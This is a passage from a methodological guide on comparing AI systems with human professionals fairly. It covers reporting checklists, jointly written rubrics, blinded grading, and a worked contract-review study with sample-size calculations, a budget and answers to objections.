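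If the developer refuses to take part, the evaluator can buy the product and offer outsiders a prize for getting the best work from it. Metaculus offered $50,000 in prizes to people who built forecasting bots. It also entered its own bots, which ran leading models with a standard prompt, and none of them finished in the top ten. Testing the models with only that prompt would therefore have underestimated what AI could do. Metaculus chose its bot team by scores on questions that were not used in the comparison with professionals, so lucky scores on those questions could not inflate the team's result.

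The final report should state the system's exact version, the prompts, the tools, the computing power used and the number of attempts on each task. If the system makes ten attempts and picks one itself, the evaluator should treat the selection as part of the product, but if a person picks, the evaluator should count that person's time as a cost.

Even in medicine, study reports often omit these details. CONSORT-AI, an extension of the main checklist for clinical trials, adds 14 items about the AI, including the skills people need to use it and how they handle its inputs and outputs (*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). A later review of 65 trials, *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, found that the typical trial reported 90% of what CONSORT-AI asks for. But the trials often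 left out the version of the algorithm, how to get access to it, and any reference to a protocol, which readers need to repeat a study or check it against its plan. Only three of the 52 journals in the review endorsed or required the checklist.

### Let the developer and its critics agree on the rubric

In an **adversarial collaboration**, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree in advance how they will interpret the results. In a well-known early example from the 1980s, the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had reached opposite conclusions about whether people perform better when they help set their own goals. They planned joint experiments with Edwin Locke as a neutral third party, and traced most of the disagreement to an honest difference in their instructions. Latham had explained the reasons for the goals he assigned, while Erez had simply told people what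 to do.

The developer and a sceptical professional body would each nominate an expert and agree on a neutral chair. These three would write the rubric for each task before any person or AI has answered it, so that they cannot adjust the points to suit work they have seen. The developer's expert would see the tasks while writing the rubric, so the AI version must be frozen beforehand.

When the experts disagree about whether an item deserves points, they can mark it as disputed, and the evaluator can calculate the result with and without the disputed items. The dispute doesn't matter if the AI leads either way, but if its lead depends on those items, the evaluator should tell readers.

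The rubric will also miss some good points. Graders should be able to propose additions, and the chair should accept or reject them without knowing who wrote the answer that prompted them. Accepted additions should apply to both sides. Both sides should also be able to appeal, as the teams could in the TREC Legal Track.

### Blind the graders, and test whether the blinding works

All work, whether by a professional or the AI, should use the same template, fonts and headings. Where appearance is part of the job, graders can mark it separately. Two graders mark each piece of work, and a third decides when their marks differ widely. The evaluator reports how often the graders agreed, using a measure such as kappa that corrects for chance agreement.

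After marking each answer, graders should guess whether a person or an AI wrote it. If they can't tell, between 45% and 55% of 400 independent guesses should be right. A higher share doesn't prove bias, because a grader may guess "AI" when the work is unusually thorough. A more direct test is to have an editor rewrite a few human answers in the AI's style without changing their content. If the scores change, graders are responding to style.

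### Publish every arm, severe errors and costs

The evaluator publishes the results of every arm, including any that are unfavorable to either side. It reports severe errors separately, because an average can hide them when they are rare. It also reports the money and time each arm required, including the time people spent checking the AI's work.

STREAM is the most useful checklist for the report. It has 28 criteria, and assessors give one point for each that a report meets and half a point for each that it partly meets. For human baselines, it covers the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, their time limit, their resources and how long they took. All of this must be in one document, so a developer can't disclose the baseline's weaknesses only in an old paper that few people will read.

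*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on three leading models against STREAM and found that the developers included many details inconsistently and omitted a few entirely. In AI research generally, human baselines are often missing. The review of language-model tests in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recorded a human baseline in 146 cases and none in 305.

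STARD-AI, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, would suit tests like Microsoft's better than CONSORT-AI, which is for clinical trials. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* explains that much of the evidence for diagnostic AI had appeared without AI-specific reporting rules. Outside medicine, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists similar requirements, including a plan before the test, a pilot and checks for leaked tasks. The checklists of two large AI conferences are much less thorough. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) reports that one checklist covers eight of 22 common concerns about evaluation methods and the other covers six.

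None of these checklists can fix a bad study. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can satisfy STREAM even if the test it describes is highly flawed. For example, a developer could fully disclose that it gave tired trainees ten minutes and no books. The earlier steps in this protocol are meant to prevent such unfair comparisons.

### A worked example: reviewing contracts

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an AI system, working alone, reviews ordinary business contracts better than in-house lawyers with their usual references. The heads of several legal departments choose a margin of 5 points on a 100-point scale, roughly the number of points lost for missing one issue of medium importance. The figures that follow are invented but meant to be realistic.

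Thirty companies list every contract their legal departments reviewed in the latest quarter. A computer draws 200, and a paralegal replaces names and prices. Each file includes the original request and some background on the deal. The reviewer must list the problems in order of importance, propose new wording and advise the client whether to sign. LawGeex's test gave no credit for such advice.

The evaluator recruits 50 in-house lawyers from other companies, half of them senior. No lawyer sees the same contract twice. There are five arms:

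- With references: each lawyer reviews eight contracts using checklists, templates and legal databases, but no generative AI. This makes 400 reviews, two per contract.
- With AI: each lawyer reviews eight other contracts using the same references and the AI system, for another 400 reviews.
- AI alone: the system reviews all 200 contracts twice, for 400 reviews.
- Team: 25 pairs review four contracts each, with the senior lawyer checking the other's work.
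- From memory: 20 of the lawyers review four contracts each without references, to allow comparison with older studies.

*Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs* describes several multi-reader designs in which each doctor reads only some of the cases. The main arms here follow one that gives every reader the same workload and every case the same number of readers. If all 50 lawyers reviewed all 200 contracts, the evaluator would pay for 10,000 reviews in each arm.

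The sample size depends on four kinds of variation, each expressed as a standard deviation:

- *T* = 15 points, for how much the AI's advantage varies from contract to contract
- *P* = 8 points, for how much lawyers differ in average skill
- *E* = 16 points, for the remaining unpredictability of one lawyer's review
- *A* = 8 points, for the difference between one run of the AI and another

With *n* contracts, *m* lawyers, *h* human reviews and *a* AI reviews, the standard error of the AI's lead is the square root of

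*T*²/*n* + *P*²/*m* + *E*²/*h* + *A*²/*a* = 225/200 + 64/50 + 256/400 + 64/400 ≈ 3.2

or about 1.8 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 3.5 points either side of the measured lead. For an 80% chance of showing that the AI leads by more than the margin, its true lead has to exceed the margin by 2.8 standard errors, which is 5 points. So the study can reliably detect a true lead of 10.

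The same formula shows why the comparison needs many lawyers and many contracts. If four lawyers did all 400 human reviews, the second term would rise from 1.3 to 16 and the standard error to 4.2 points. If there were only five contracts, as in LawGeex's test, the first term would be 45 and the standard error at least 6.7 points, however many lawyers took part. LawGeex's five NDAs were probably more alike than 200 mixed contracts, so its test's actual standard error may have been lower.

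Before setting these numbers, the evaluator should run a pilot, because guesses about variation can be badly wrong. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations in each condition for experiments that measure reaction times. A reaction takes about a second and a contract review about 90 minutes, so the legal study will have far less data and can detect only larger differences. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that a common smaller design in language research, with three raters and 100 items, usually misses all but very large effects.

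The lawyers' gain from using the AI is easier to measure, because each lawyer works both with and without it, so differences in their general skill cancel out. If the gain varies by 10 points between contracts and 6 between lawyers, the standard error is about 1.6 points, and the study has an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 4.4 points. The result for teams will be much less precise, with a standard error of nearly 3 points if pairs vary as much as individual lawyers do.

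At $150 an hour for lawyers, the budget is roughly as follows:

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' reviews | 1,530 hours | $230,000 |
| Bonuses for quality | A fifth of their pay | $46,000 |
| Rubrics | 200 contracts, 4 hours each | $120,000 |
| Grading | 1,680 hours | $252,000 |
| Removing confidential details | 400 paralegal hours at $60 | $24,000 |
| Pilot | 200 hours | $30,000 |
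| Manager, statistician and engineer | Six months | $200,000 |
| AI use and software | | $20,000 |
| Total | | $922,000 |

The grading hours allow for two graders to spend half an hour each on every review, a third grader for some disagreements, and grading of the saved 15- and 30-minute versions on 50 contracts. Grading costs more than the lawyers' reviews.

The plan fixes the conclusion for each possible confidence interval for the AI's lead:

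- If the whole interval is above 5 points, the AI is better.
- If the whole interval lies between −5 and 5, the two are practically equal.
- If the whole interval is below −5, the lawyers are better.
- In any other case, the study has not settled the question.

Suppose the AI averages 78 and the lawyers 71, a lead of 7 points with an interval from 3.5 to 10.5. The AI has scored significantly higher, and a developer would probably announce that it beats lawyers. Under the registered rule, though, the study hasn't shown that the difference is large enough to matter. The evaluator could write the headline for each possible outcome in advance.

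The evaluator can call the AI better only if it also meets a limit on severe errors, because an AI that writes excellent reviews but occasionally overlooks an unlimited indemnity may be worse than a mediocre lawyer. The rubric experts list in advance which mistakes count as severe. The confidence interval must rule out a severe-error rate 4 or more percentage points above the lawyers'. If both sides make such mistakes in 5% of reviews, and the reviews are independent, the interval will extend about 3 points either way and the AI will pass about three times in four. A stricter limit would require many more reviews.

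### A cheaper version

For about $160,000, the evaluator could use 60 contracts and 20 lawyers. Each lawyer reviews six contracts using their normal references, and the AI reviews each contract once. One grader marks every review and a second checks a quarter of them. The evaluator would still keep the random draw, the registered plan, the blinding and the jointly written rubrics, because they prevent bias, which a larger sample can't do.

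The standard error rises to about 3.2 points, so the confidence interval extends more than 6 points on either side of the estimate. The study can still detect a large difference, but the AI's true lead must be about 14 points for the study to have an 80% chance of showing that the lead exceeds the margin. The study can't show that the two are practically equal, because an interval more than 12 points wide can't fit between −5 and 5.

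The cheaper version also omits the arms with AI assistance and teams. A company deciding whether to replace its reviewers would learn something from it, but a company deciding whether to buy the AI for its lawyers would learn little. If the second decision is more common, the evaluator should drop the AI-alone arm and test lawyers with and without the AI.

### Objections

Nearly a million dollars is a lot to spend on testing one product, but most of it pays for the contracts, rubrics and human reviews, which can be used to test several products at once. Grading 400 reviews from each additional AI system would add about $60,000, so a study of five systems would cost about $230,000 per system. A group of large companies could share this cost, and avoiding one bad purchase might save them more than the study costs.

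A more serious objection is that the AI will be out of date before the results appear. The evaluator can shorten the delay by finishing the human reviews first and running each new AI version when it comes out. Twenty graders could mark 400 new reviews with about 20 hours of work each. They would also have to mark some of the old human reviews, or they would know that every review came from an AI.

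A stored human baseline also goes out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares current models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own firm, objected that the human scores all came from one exercise in 2024, so the AI had kept improving while the human scores stayed fixed. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in defending its forecasters, but the objection is sound. Metaculus avoids the problem by having professionals answer new questions in each round. For contracts, a smaller group of lawyers could review a fresh sample every year to check whether the old baseline still holds.

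Tasks may also leak into an AI's training data. Forecasting has the best protection, because nobody knows the answers when people and bots commit to their predictions. In mathematics, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the First Proof test used problems the AI models had not seen before. In most professional work, graders can't wait for an outcome. A bad contract clause, for example, may do no harm for ten years. The next best protection is to use recent private contracts and select them only after the developer has frozen its system. Once the AI has run on the developer's computers, the evaluator should assume that the developer could have copied the contracts, whatever it has promised, and use new ones for the next version.

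Some lawyers will refuse to work without AI, as many programmers did in METR's second trial. The evaluator assigns the contracts, so participants can't hold back the tasks on which they most want help, which removes part of METR's problem. The evaluator can also calculate how much the lawyers who refuse would have to differ from the rest to change the conclusion. Suppose a fifth of the lawyers refuse, and the AI leads the rest by 12 points. The overall lead would fall below 5 points only if the lawyers who refused would have beaten the AI by more than 23 points (0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 23 = 5), which is hard to believe of people who say they can't work without it.

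If most lawyers refuse, the evaluator should drop the ban on AI. The study would then test whether the new system alone does better than lawyers using the AI tools they already have.
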